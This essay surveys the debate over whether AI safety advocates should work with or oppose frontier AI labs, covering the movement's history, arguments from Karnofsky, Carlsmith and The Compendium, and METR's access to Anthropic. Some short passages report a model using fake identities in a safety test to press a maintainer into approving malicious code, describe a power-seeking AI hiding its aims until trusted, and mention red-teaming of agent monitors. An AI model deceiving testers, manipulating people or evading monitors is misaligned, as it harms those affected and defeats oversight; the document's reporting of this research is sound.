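# Should AI safety advocates cooperate with frontier AI labs or oppose them?

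## How AI safety advocates became divided over the labs

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. AI safety advocates are people who work to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI, through research, policy or campaigning. Many of them worry most about superintelligence, AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. They fear that people could lose control of such a system, and that the results could be as bad as human extinction. The labs are still building more capable models, and advocates disagree about whether to cooperate with the labs or oppose them.

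Some advocates favour engaging with labs to make them safer, by working for them, advising them, testing their models or agreeing voluntary standards with them. Others favour opposing labs as adversaries that outsiders must restrain through law, public campaigns or protest.

Advocates' approaches range from cooperation with the labs to opposition. At one end, advocates take lab jobs. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, to join Anthropic and help design the character of its model, Claude. Others test models from outside. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's safety team, founded the Alignment Research Center, which later incubated an organisation that evaluates the companies' systems, according to *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly history of the movement by Campos and Schiff. Some advocates fund labs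 or invest in them. Public criticism is compatible with both cooperation and opposition, and some of it comes from the labs' own researchers. Lobbying for binding law usually counts as opposition, though an advocate can also draft rules with a company.

Protest is newer. In 2025 Michaël Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people rallied outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. Protesters do not always make extreme demands. One demand at that rally was for a conditional pause, in which a lab commits to stop building stronger models if the other leading labs verifiably do the same. Most groups have avoided the more radical tactic of civil disobedience, meaning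 peaceful but deliberate lawbreaking. PauseAI, one of the main protest groups, forbids its members to do anything illegal. When an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence.

### How the movement and the labs grew together

Advocates and labs have common origins, which is partly why their disagreement is so bitter. In the 1990s the Extropians mailing list was a forum for people who hoped technology would transform human life. Its prominent voices included Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager; Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind; and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky then wanted superhuman AI as fast as possible, according to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*. (Justen works at a journalism centre that Open Philanthropy, now called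 Coefficient Giving, helps to fund.) In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It began by trying to speed up artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outdoes humans at any cognitive task, and turned to the dangers in 2005.

At a party after the 2010 Singularity Summit, Yudkowsky introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel was the lead donor to MIRI, the institute that warned about AGI. Within weeks he also became the first major investor in DeepMind, which set out to build AGI. In 2015, Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI, by Justen's account to prevent Hassabis from creating an "AGI dictatorship".

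The clearest record of why advocates wanted to be close to a lab is Open Philanthropy's (2017) explanation of its decision to give OpenAI $30 million over three years. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with another director. The foundation reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

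Advocates still argue about that grant. Critics say it helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up AI. Defenders answer that without it, OpenAI would have raised money a little sooner or from somebody else. In a forum thread, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a defender who had discussed the period with Karnofsky put the probability that OpenAI would not have started without the foundation at "effectively 0%". That seems right, but it is an easy claim to defend because OpenAI already existed in 2017. Another participant asked whether, without the $30 million, OpenAI would have achieved enough to win Microsoft's $1 billion investment before its money ran out. That question is harder, and the thread doesn't contain enough evidence to answer it.

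In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic with at least nine other former OpenAI employees, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). They reportedly doubted that OpenAI's leaders took safety seriously enough. People close to the safety movement supplied much of the early money. Anthropic announced that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led its first funding round, and that Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, took part. It said Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second. Staff also moved between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024, and Karnofsky joined the company in January 2025.

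Anthropic's founders hoped to start a "race to the top", in which a safety-minded lab makes its rivals compete on safety. Not everyone in the movement accepts that they started one. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a 2025 critique, argues that the founders made choices from the outset that significantly sped up AI development.

### Why most advocates avoided a fight

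By 2022, readers were regularly asking the blogger Scott Alexander why people who thought AI could end the world stayed on such good terms with the companies building it. In his answer on Astral Codex Ten, he conceded that the arrangement looked odd, comparing it to oil companies and environmental activists attending the same parties as members of one "fossil fuel community". But he thought hostility toward the AI companies would backfire.

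Alexander's main argument was that a shaming campaign would hurt the companies most susceptible to shame. In 2022 those were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had safety teams and took the movement's arguments seriously. If they slowed down, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called warnings about existential risk irresponsible. Alexander illustrated the choice with invented dates: superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044, or from China in 2048. American regulation might slow all the American companies together, but it would not apply to China.

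Safety advocates also had a good deal to lose by opposing the labs. The labs paid for safety research and gave the researchers access to their latest models. The movement needed to recruit AI researchers, and a fight with the labs might lead them to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Friendly companies might agree to stopgap measures, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results. Alexander found the case for turning on the labs "pretty slim".

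The argument depends heavily on the invented dates. A four-year delay may not be worth a less careful winner, but Alexander acknowledged that the real dates might be 2030 and 2060, and thirty more years of safety research would change the tradeoff considerably. The argument also depends on the leading labs staying more careful than the ones behind them, and nobody in 2022 could be sure how the leaders would behave once they were competing for a mass market.

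### The turning point of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, and the public began to pay attention to AI risk. Advocates now had an audience outside the labs, and two public statements from that spring show how differently they used the attention.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and the letter urged governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. It quoted OpenAI's suggestion that leading developers might at some point need to limit the growth of the computing power they used, and replied, "That point is now." The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that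 other AI research could continue, as could the use of products already on the market. Fortune (2023) reported that the first 1,100 or so signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The total later passed 31,000.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei among the signatories, along with the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Meta's leaders did not sign.

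Following the letter would have required a leading lab to delay its next model. The statement contained no deadline, no remedy and no criticism of any company, so a chief executive could sign it and carry on training larger models the next day. It was still a gain for engagement, because the heads of three competing labs had publicly agreed that their technology might cause human extinction, which made it harder for politicians to dismiss the idea as science fiction. But the statement committed the labs to nothing, and the admission made it harder for them to avoid explaining why they were building the technology at all.

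More advocates then turned to the public. Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that a six-month pause was too little and that "we need to shut it all down", and MIRI later moved into public opposition. Campos and Schiff describe a growing part of the movement adopting traditional activism to counterbalance the industry's influence. On 29 September 2023, protesters gathered at Meta's building in San Francisco to object to "irreversible proliferation", meaning the release of models that nobody can later withdraw. The organiser Holly Elmore and the YouTuber Rob Miles, who both attended, discuss whether such protests help in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*.

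That same month the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good), held a debate on whether to seek a pause. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against one, chiefly because safety research needs feedback. Engineers get complex systems right by seeing how they go wrong, choosing a correction and trying again. During a pause, researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought they could already align fairly well. Belrose pointed to the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when the field had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on and produced theory that, in Belrose's view, did little to help and sometimes misled.

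Elmore, who now runs PauseAI US, argued that a pause would put the burden of proof on the companies, where it belonged. They would have to show that their product was safe enough to develop, whereas without a pause they were free to proceed until somebody showed that it was too dangerous. Elmore expected the demand for a pause to do some good even if no government granted it. A company facing an anxious public has a reason to invite outside testers in, so pressure could strengthen the position of people doing evaluations. Alexander had expected hostility to end the movement's access to models, but Elmore expected pressure to increase it.

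These arguments conflict over how much safety research remains to be done with existing models. If years of useful work remain, a pause would give researchers more time and hold them back little, but if they have already learned nearly all they can from current models, they would waste most of that time. No pause followed, so neither view was tested.

### Critics who see one camp

Some outsiders think the dispute is misconceived because advocates and labs were never really separate. They include AI ethics scholars, who study present harms such as biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Timnit Gebru, whom Google controversially fired in 2020, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the labs and the people who warn about them came from a single ideology. They call it TESCREAL, an acronym for a family of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, rationalism,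 effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the distant future matters greatly to what we should do now).

Their best evidence is the early history: the Extropians list, Thiel's two investments, the OpenAI grant and the money behind Anthropic. They can also point out that AI companies benefit from talk of extinction. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), which tries to reconcile the two fields, accepts this. Such talk makes the companies' technology sound immensely powerful, which attracts investors and recruits, and it can tilt regulation in their favour. Ethics researchers add that it draws money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming.

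Advocates reply that the acronym lumps together distinct ideas and that a shared ancestry does not refute an argument about risk. Yudkowsky came from the same mailing list as Legg, but he later demanded that companies like Legg's shut down. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared a MIRI text with a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. They found that MIRI wanted international action to halt or strictly control AI, while Andreessen treated regulation as an obstacle to human flourishing. One text from each group is limited evidence, but it suggests that a common origin explains little about what people now want. The two fields are also closer than the quarrel implies, since the pause letter cited a paper that Gebru co-wrote as part of its evidence of serious risk.

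Accelerationists, who want faster AI development and little regulation, say that safety advocacy is a bid for regulatory capture, meaning regulation that benefits the companies it ought to restrain. In September 2026, after the heads of four labs endorsed a slower pace, the former Trump official David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

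Alexander, himself an advocate, supplied some of the best evidence for this charge. His 2022 post suggested rules under which only three big companies could research AGI, slowly and carefully. He predicted that the rules would satisfy the safety movement and "delight the three big tech companies", and he called one version of the approach "company-approved regulatory capture". He disliked the idea but was willing to accept it. The charge also makes Muehlhauser's two roles look bad, since he directed grants for AI governance while sitting on the board of a company that such governance would affect. Even insiders have taken the comparison with oil seriously. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the model-testing organisation METR, remarked that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong."

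The advocates' reply is strongest where their demands would hurt every lab. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It is hard to see how any company would benefit from that. Industry money has also gone to the other side. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman is among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of political funds that launched with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour a "pro-AI agenda". Sacks could answer that Anthropic's interests differ from OpenAI's, and he would be right to suspect licensing rules written with a lab's help. Many of the movement's own campaigners share that suspicion. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that advocates should not trust the industry or "allow it to set the narrative".

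## The case for working with the labs

Holden Karnofsky gave one of the fullest recent defences of engagement in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, told listeners that his wife was the company's president and co-founder, and that he was "not exactly a neutral party". His marriage gives him a financial interest in Anthropic wherever he works. He cited this as one reason for taking the job, because much of a non-profit's value lies in its neutrality, which he could not offer.

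Karnofsky's argument still deserves an answer on its merits. When Wiblin asked him how well humanity was handling AI on a scale of 0 to 10, he said "pretty close to a 0". He would like the world to develop AI much more slowly, but he disagrees with the labs' opponents about how much a careful company or person can slow it down by staying out.

### Who would slow down?

Many advocates see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Every developer would rather go slowly, but each goes fast because it fears the others will get ahead, and the result is an outcome none of them wanted. On this view, a company that races is like a person who litters, in that the world would be better if everyone who thinks that way stopped.

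Karnofsky accepts the principle about litter but thinks it doesn't apply to AI developers, because too many of them don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks. He suspects others would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business of all time. He thinks such people would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting.

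He then considered what would happen if everyone in the world who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies. Progress would slow, because some talented people who now improve AI would be doing something else. But he expected only "a slight slowing down", since the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome the delay itself, but he thought it would do less good than the harm caused by the labs losing the people most concerned with safety.

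Karnofsky gave no figures for any of this, and later events have weakened the first step of his argument. Fourteen months after the interview, the heads of four labs endorsed a slower pace. If they meant it, several leading developers wish they could slow down, and the race is more of a coordination problem than he allowed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) treats it partly as one and proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Karnofsky's point still holds for any developer that refuses to join, and one determined company might be enough to make the agreement fail.

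### Cheap safety measures and the race to the top

If leaving achieves little, the case for staying depends on what a lab can do only while it competes. Karnofsky's main answer is that a company with a leading product has to find safeguards that work without ruining the product. Rivals can then adopt those safeguards easily, and they come under pressure if they don't. A leading lab can also tell the world how the most capable models behave, whatever its competitors do.

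Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy uses competition for reputation to spread safety practices. A lab adopts a safety practice, publishes it and remains commercially successful. Its reputation helps it hire researchers who care about the risks, so rivals who want those researchers have to match or improve on the practice. Governments can later require what the leading companies have already shown to be affordable.

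The best example of one lab's safety policy influencing others is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in 2023, which sets out the safeguards its models need as their capabilities grow. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) says the RSP apparently influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which produced similar policies within about a year. By February 2025, METR's *Updates* listed policies from eight companies, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Some of the credit belongs to governments, which were also pushing for such policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them. Similar policies don't prove that the companies' safeguards are equally strong. Rivals may also follow a leading lab that weakens its policy, which is why critics objected when Anthropic revised the RSP in 2026.

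Karnofsky's precedent for changing companies is Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals. Many animal advocates were then protesting with fake blood, handing out vegan leaflets and hoping for an eventual ban on factory farming. The foundation hired Lewis Bollard, who thought campaigners would do better by targeting corporations, and it funded advocates who asked grocers and fast-food companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs. Once some had agreed, others quickly followed. Karnofsky put adherence to the pledges at around 50%, "maybe more", and said this was probably the foundation's most successful programme. A law would have done more for the hens, but pledges were easier to win, because interest groups fight over every line of a law and ten protesters could embarrass a company into agreeing.

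This is an odd precedent for taking a job at a lab. The campaigners won by threatening companies with bad publicity and protesting again when companies broke their word, not by going to work for egg producers. Their success supports pressuring companies without waiting for legislation, which is close to what Holly Elmore of PauseAI US recommends. Karnofsky makes a narrower claim for insiders: somebody has to work out the equivalent of the cage-free standard, a measure cheap enough for a company to accept and useful enough to matter, and people inside a lab are well placed to do it. He also said that he saw no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy.

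Partial compliance is a bigger problem for AI safety pledges than for cage-free egg pledges. Hens benefit from each company that keeps its promise, even if others don't, but one careless lab could cause a catastrophe for everybody. Karnofsky replies that partial adoption would still help, because the careful companies' AIs could detect and counter a rogue system. That would work only if the careful companies had the stronger AIs, so his argument requires them to stay at the frontier.

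### Taking a job at a lab

Karnofsky doesn't think everyone who worries about AI should join Anthropic, and 80,000 Hours is even more cautious. Its review of lab jobs, last substantially updated in August 2024, drew on three surveys of people it considers experts and gives its recommendation as "it's complicated". The review favours research on making AI systems safe, work on governance and company safety policies, and information security, including protecting models from theft. People in these jobs can use stronger models and more computing power than they could outside the labs.

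The review also warns that most lab jobs, including those in marketing and communications, mainly help the company succeed and bring powerful AI closer. It generally advises against work that mainly speeds up AI. The 80,000 Hours job board follows the same distinction. It has listed 39 openings at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind, all in safety, policy or security.

80,000 Hours thinks applicants have a weak argument when they say that taking a harmful job does no harm because somebody else would take it anyway. A company that offers someone a job presumably expects better work from them than from the next candidate, and high salaries suggest that the labs are short of talent. A shortage would also count against Karnofsky, because the scarcer the talent, the more AI progress would slow if people worried about AI left.

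Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he accepts many of the critics' premises. He puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would forbid all of them, including Anthropic, to try. But he doesn't think this means Anthropic should shut down alone, because some of its rivals would carry on. He wants the world to restrain AI development and learn how to make AI safe, and he thinks a lab can help with both, for instance by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation.

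The work on Claude's character also suited Carlsmith because he had spent years writing about AI risk. He acknowledged that most of the danger may come from models that disobey the document describing how they should behave, in which case improving the document's wording would do little good. He said he would leave if he concluded that joining had been a mistake.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the EA Forum, advises against taking even safety jobs at the labs. It argues that no lab has a workable approach to aligning smarter-than-human AI, that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much, and that a contract may stop employees from taking important discoveries elsewhere. Carlsmith largely agrees that the labs lack a workable approach, but he is more hopeful about what an extra person can do. Neither side has a good way to measure how much difference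 one person makes.

### What outsiders learn from access

Cooperation also lets outsiders examine what the labs would otherwise keep private. METR has done this at several companies. Its first Frontier Risk Report drew on tests of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. In 2026 METR staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and, with Redwood Research, three weeks attacking OpenAI's. They found new vulnerabilities in both.

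Access to labs has not stopped METR from criticising them. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said about automated AI research and wrote that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic then gave METR more access, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". This was meant to let the company be publicly accountable without publishing information that was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors.

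The main result so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speedup came from AI doing AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks interviewing around fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

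METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On that index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before it (METR's 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

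Outsiders could not have established the steady acceleration from public information. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. The steady acceleration appears only when the unreleased models are included.

But Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms, but it could not publish key measures of progress or details of the bottlenecks ahead. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how one lab doubled its pace might help others do the same. The redactions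 also mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement on an important question.

There were other limits. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, a figure advocates would like to know. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

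Even so, the assessment helped outsiders to challenge the company. Anthropic's RSP sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress, meaning roughly doubled its earlier pace. That same week, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that it already had. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and was writing personally. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met the acceleration threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather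 than what it had observed. METR's publication may have hastened the change, though Anthropic had already said it was close.

Before the assessment came out, Cotra warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) against relying too much on arrangements like this one. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, so an auditor has no agreed standard to apply. Cotra argues that the field can't develop a standard if it has to rely on opaque judgement.

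Government testers have also depended on the labs' consent. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models under similar voluntary arrangements. The company supplies the model, officials contribute expertise in areas like hacking and weapons, and the company learns about dangerous faults early. The agreements gave the institutes no power to block a release.

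Such tests can still reveal alarming behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities during a test by the British institute to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute said it found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing METR's investigation and accepted the redactions as necessary to get a report at all. But he also urged Congress to subpoena the company and read the full version, which a legislature can do without a lab's consent.

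### Do worried employees speed up the race?

Remmelt Ellen, whose 2025 critique called Anthropic's founders moderate accelerationists, thinks much of the damage came before Anthropic existed. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. He argued for scaling up language models as fast as possible and delaying their release, so that OpenAI would have time to make them safe. Several future founders of Anthropic also researched "scaling laws", which describe how a model's performance improves with size, data and computing power, and published their findings where rivals could read them. Ellen rejects the excuse that someone else would soon have done the same, because Google's leaders held back from investing on that scale until ChatGPT alarmed them.

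Ellen may be right about 2019 and Karnofsky about 2025. A company's decision matters a great deal when it is the only one scaling up aggressively, and less when several rich companies are doing so. But the early decisions helped create the crowded field that Karnofsky now cites as a reason to stay in it.

The disagreement depends on how much researchers who join a lab speed up AI beyond what rivals would have done anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of worried researchers could join a lab and that their safety work there would cut the probability of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. They would also speed up AI, and the lost preparation time would add 1 percentage point if nobody else would have caused the same speed-up. If rivals would have caused part of it anyway, the added risk shrinks in proportion. Joining therefore lowers the overall risk only if rivals would have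 caused more than 80% of the speed-up.

| If the group stays out, rivals... | *r* | Risk added by joining | Risk removed by joining | Net change in risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| make up 90% of the lost speed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| make up 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| make up half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.3 |
| slow down as well | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | +1.3 |

Karnofsky's description of the industry fits the top row, and Ellen's description of 2019 is closer to the third. In the bottom row, the group's refusal leads rivals to slow down too, which adds half as much delay again, so joining would give up more than the group's own share of the delay. If rivals copied the safety work and doubled its benefit to 0.4 points, the break-even value of *r* would fall to 0.6.

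Speeding up AI progress may also be less harmful than it is in the example. 80,000 Hours notes that computing power would keep accumulating during a slowdown, so progress might be faster and more dangerous afterwards. Nobody knows the real values of the numbers in the example, and a person who already wants the job can easily pick ones that justify taking it.

### Salaries and shares

That temptation is stronger because labs usually pay employees partly in shares, which could lose value if the lab puts safety ahead of sales. 80,000 Hours warns that high pay makes some people stay longer than they think they should. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

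Carlsmith accepted Anthropic shares and acknowledged the conflict of interest. He cited the money he could donate and the security and freedom it would give him, and said he might give the shares up later. In the discussion afterward, another Anthropic employee said that owning shares hardly affected their decisions, and that friendships, status and the fear of being wrong were stronger pressures. A critic answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. Even if the employee is right, that is not very reassuring, because staff who gave up their shares would still face most of the pressure to agree with their colleagues.

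Employees who own shares in a lab may be more persuasive when they argue for an expensive precaution, because it will cost them money too. But Anthropic says that independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and the same reasoning applies to employees who judge whether a model is safe. Paying those employees in cash instead of shares would remove the bias that comes from owning equity, though they would still depend on the company for a salary.

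### Would one lab's pause move governments?

Some advocates accept that rivals would not slow down out of goodwill but think governments might make them. They point to Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. Afterwards, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute. If a costly decision gets officials' attention when warnings don't, a pause might get more of their attention. One proposal is for Anthropic to stop capabilities work for three months, let outsiders verify the pause and ask the other labs to join. Its supporters argue that competitors could not catch up much in that time.

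Opponents of such a pause reply that a lab can make this gesture only once and should save it until more researchers elsewhere are worried. The Mythos decision also concerned a specific danger that other organisations could confirm, whereas nobody could yet demonstrate the danger behind a pause over loss of control. The lab might have to resume work without having solved the problem. Anthropic's delay to its next training run, announced on 30 November 2026, is too recent to show how governments respond.

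Karnofsky does not rule out a pause. Speaking for himself, he said he would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he couldn't tell what the model wanted, he would ask what a pause could achieve. It might create the political will for serious regulation, or people might laugh at the "doomers" and keep racing. Carlsmith also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and he wishes he were more confident that it would do so.

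Waiting for concrete signs has a problem that Karnofsky himself described to Wiblin. An AI that wanted power might do best by being helpful and honest until people had put it in charge of nearly everything. If it never misbehaved before then, he said, researchers would be unlikely to have convincing evidence against it.

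## The case for opposing the labs

Some advocates think that working for a lab mostly helps it race, however good the employee's intentions. The fullest statement of this view is *The Compendium* (2024), by Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour and colleagues. Leahy and Alfour co-founded Conjecture, a small AI company. Another author, Andrea Miotti, runs ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

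### Why the labs race

According to Leahy and colleagues, AI progress now depends more on money and computing power than on new ideas. The people who started the race were driven by an ideological belief that AI would give extreme power to whoever built it first. Large technology companies then backed them, and Leahy and colleagues expected governments to do the same.

The labs' early history fits this account fairly well. OpenAI and then Anthropic were supposed to make AI safer, but each became another competitor.

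*The Compendium* also argues for stopping before AGI. An AI that could do everything a person does at a computer could do AI research too, and the authors expect it to improve itself quickly into a superintelligence. They think controlling a superintelligence would require Nobel-level breakthroughs and perhaps trillions of dollars, and they suspect there isn't enough time. Their argument that humanity would die out relies heavily on an analogy with the species that humans have wiped out. Many technical readers found this part underdeveloped, and the authors agreed to work on it.

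### What is wrong with voluntary safety policies?

Leahy and colleagues think the companies racing to build advanced AI have co-opted much of the work on AI safety and governance. Their main example is policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). They object, as Holly Elmore did, that an RSP puts the burden of proof the wrong way round, because a lab may continue until a test shows a problem. The company can also rewrite the policy, and nothing in it leads to enforcement by a government.

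*The Compendium* predicts that warning signs won't stop the race, because people will argue about what counts as one just when it matters. It also criticizes the labs' technical research. It argues that interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, could help companies build stronger models. Other safety methods, it says, train away visible faults one by one, which makes chatbots easier to sell and may only hide the underlying problem. It compares humans checking safety research done by AI to preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins.

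Some of these charges are stronger than others. An RSP sets out safeguards before a dangerous capability appears, so it isn't simply a policy of waiting for harm. A company also has good reason to revise its rules while nobody knows which tests work best. The claim about interpretability needs an example of a lab that used interpretability research to race faster. *The Compendium* is also unfair to Anthropic when it treats the release of Claude as contradicting the company's statement that it did not wish to speed up AI capabilities. That statement was about publishing research, and Anthropic went on to say that it had held Claude back in 2022 and released it once the gap with other public models had narrowed.

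The prediction about warning signs has proved more accurate. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and outside researchers disagreed about whether the company had crossed the RSP's acceleration threshold, and Anthropic still applied the rule itself.

If companies can't be trusted to restrain themselves, governments have to do it. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that Miotti co-wrote, proposed a global cap on the computing power used to train any one AI system, a multinational consortium to oversee the most advanced AI, and a requirement that developers show a risky experiment is safe before they run it. *Taking control* argued that 2023 was a good time to act, because AI was powerful enough to alarm people but not yet to kill them, and only a few companies could build the strongest systems.

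### Should advocates say what they really want?

In an October 2023 essay, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour accused many fellow advocates of hiding their wish to stop the race to AGI and publicly promoting milder measures such as RSPs. According to the essay, these advocates did so because they feared that asking for a halt would make them look extreme and lose influence.

The charge matters even to people who accept some tact in politics. A minister who hears twenty experts recommend better testing will reasonably conclude that this is what they want. If fifteen of them would prefer a halt, that conclusion is wrong, and the next person who asks for a halt will look like a crank.

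Leahy and Alfour's criticism doesn't apply to everyone who supports a moderate policy. Some advocates, such as Nora Belrose, oppose a pause on the merits. Others say openly that their proposal is second best. Paul Christiano defended responsible scaling policies that same month while writing that a lasting, enforced global pause would reduce the risk further. Carlsmith was also open about his doubts when he joined Anthropic. Leahy and Alfour can fairly demand this candour, but advocates can meet that demand and still work at a lab.

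### MIRI gives up on solving the problem in time

MIRI spent most of its history on mathematical research into how to make a powerful AI safe. By the end of 2020, its leaders had said their main line of research had largely failed. In January 2024, the institute announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its new aim was to persuade the major powers to halt frontier AI development worldwide. In 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

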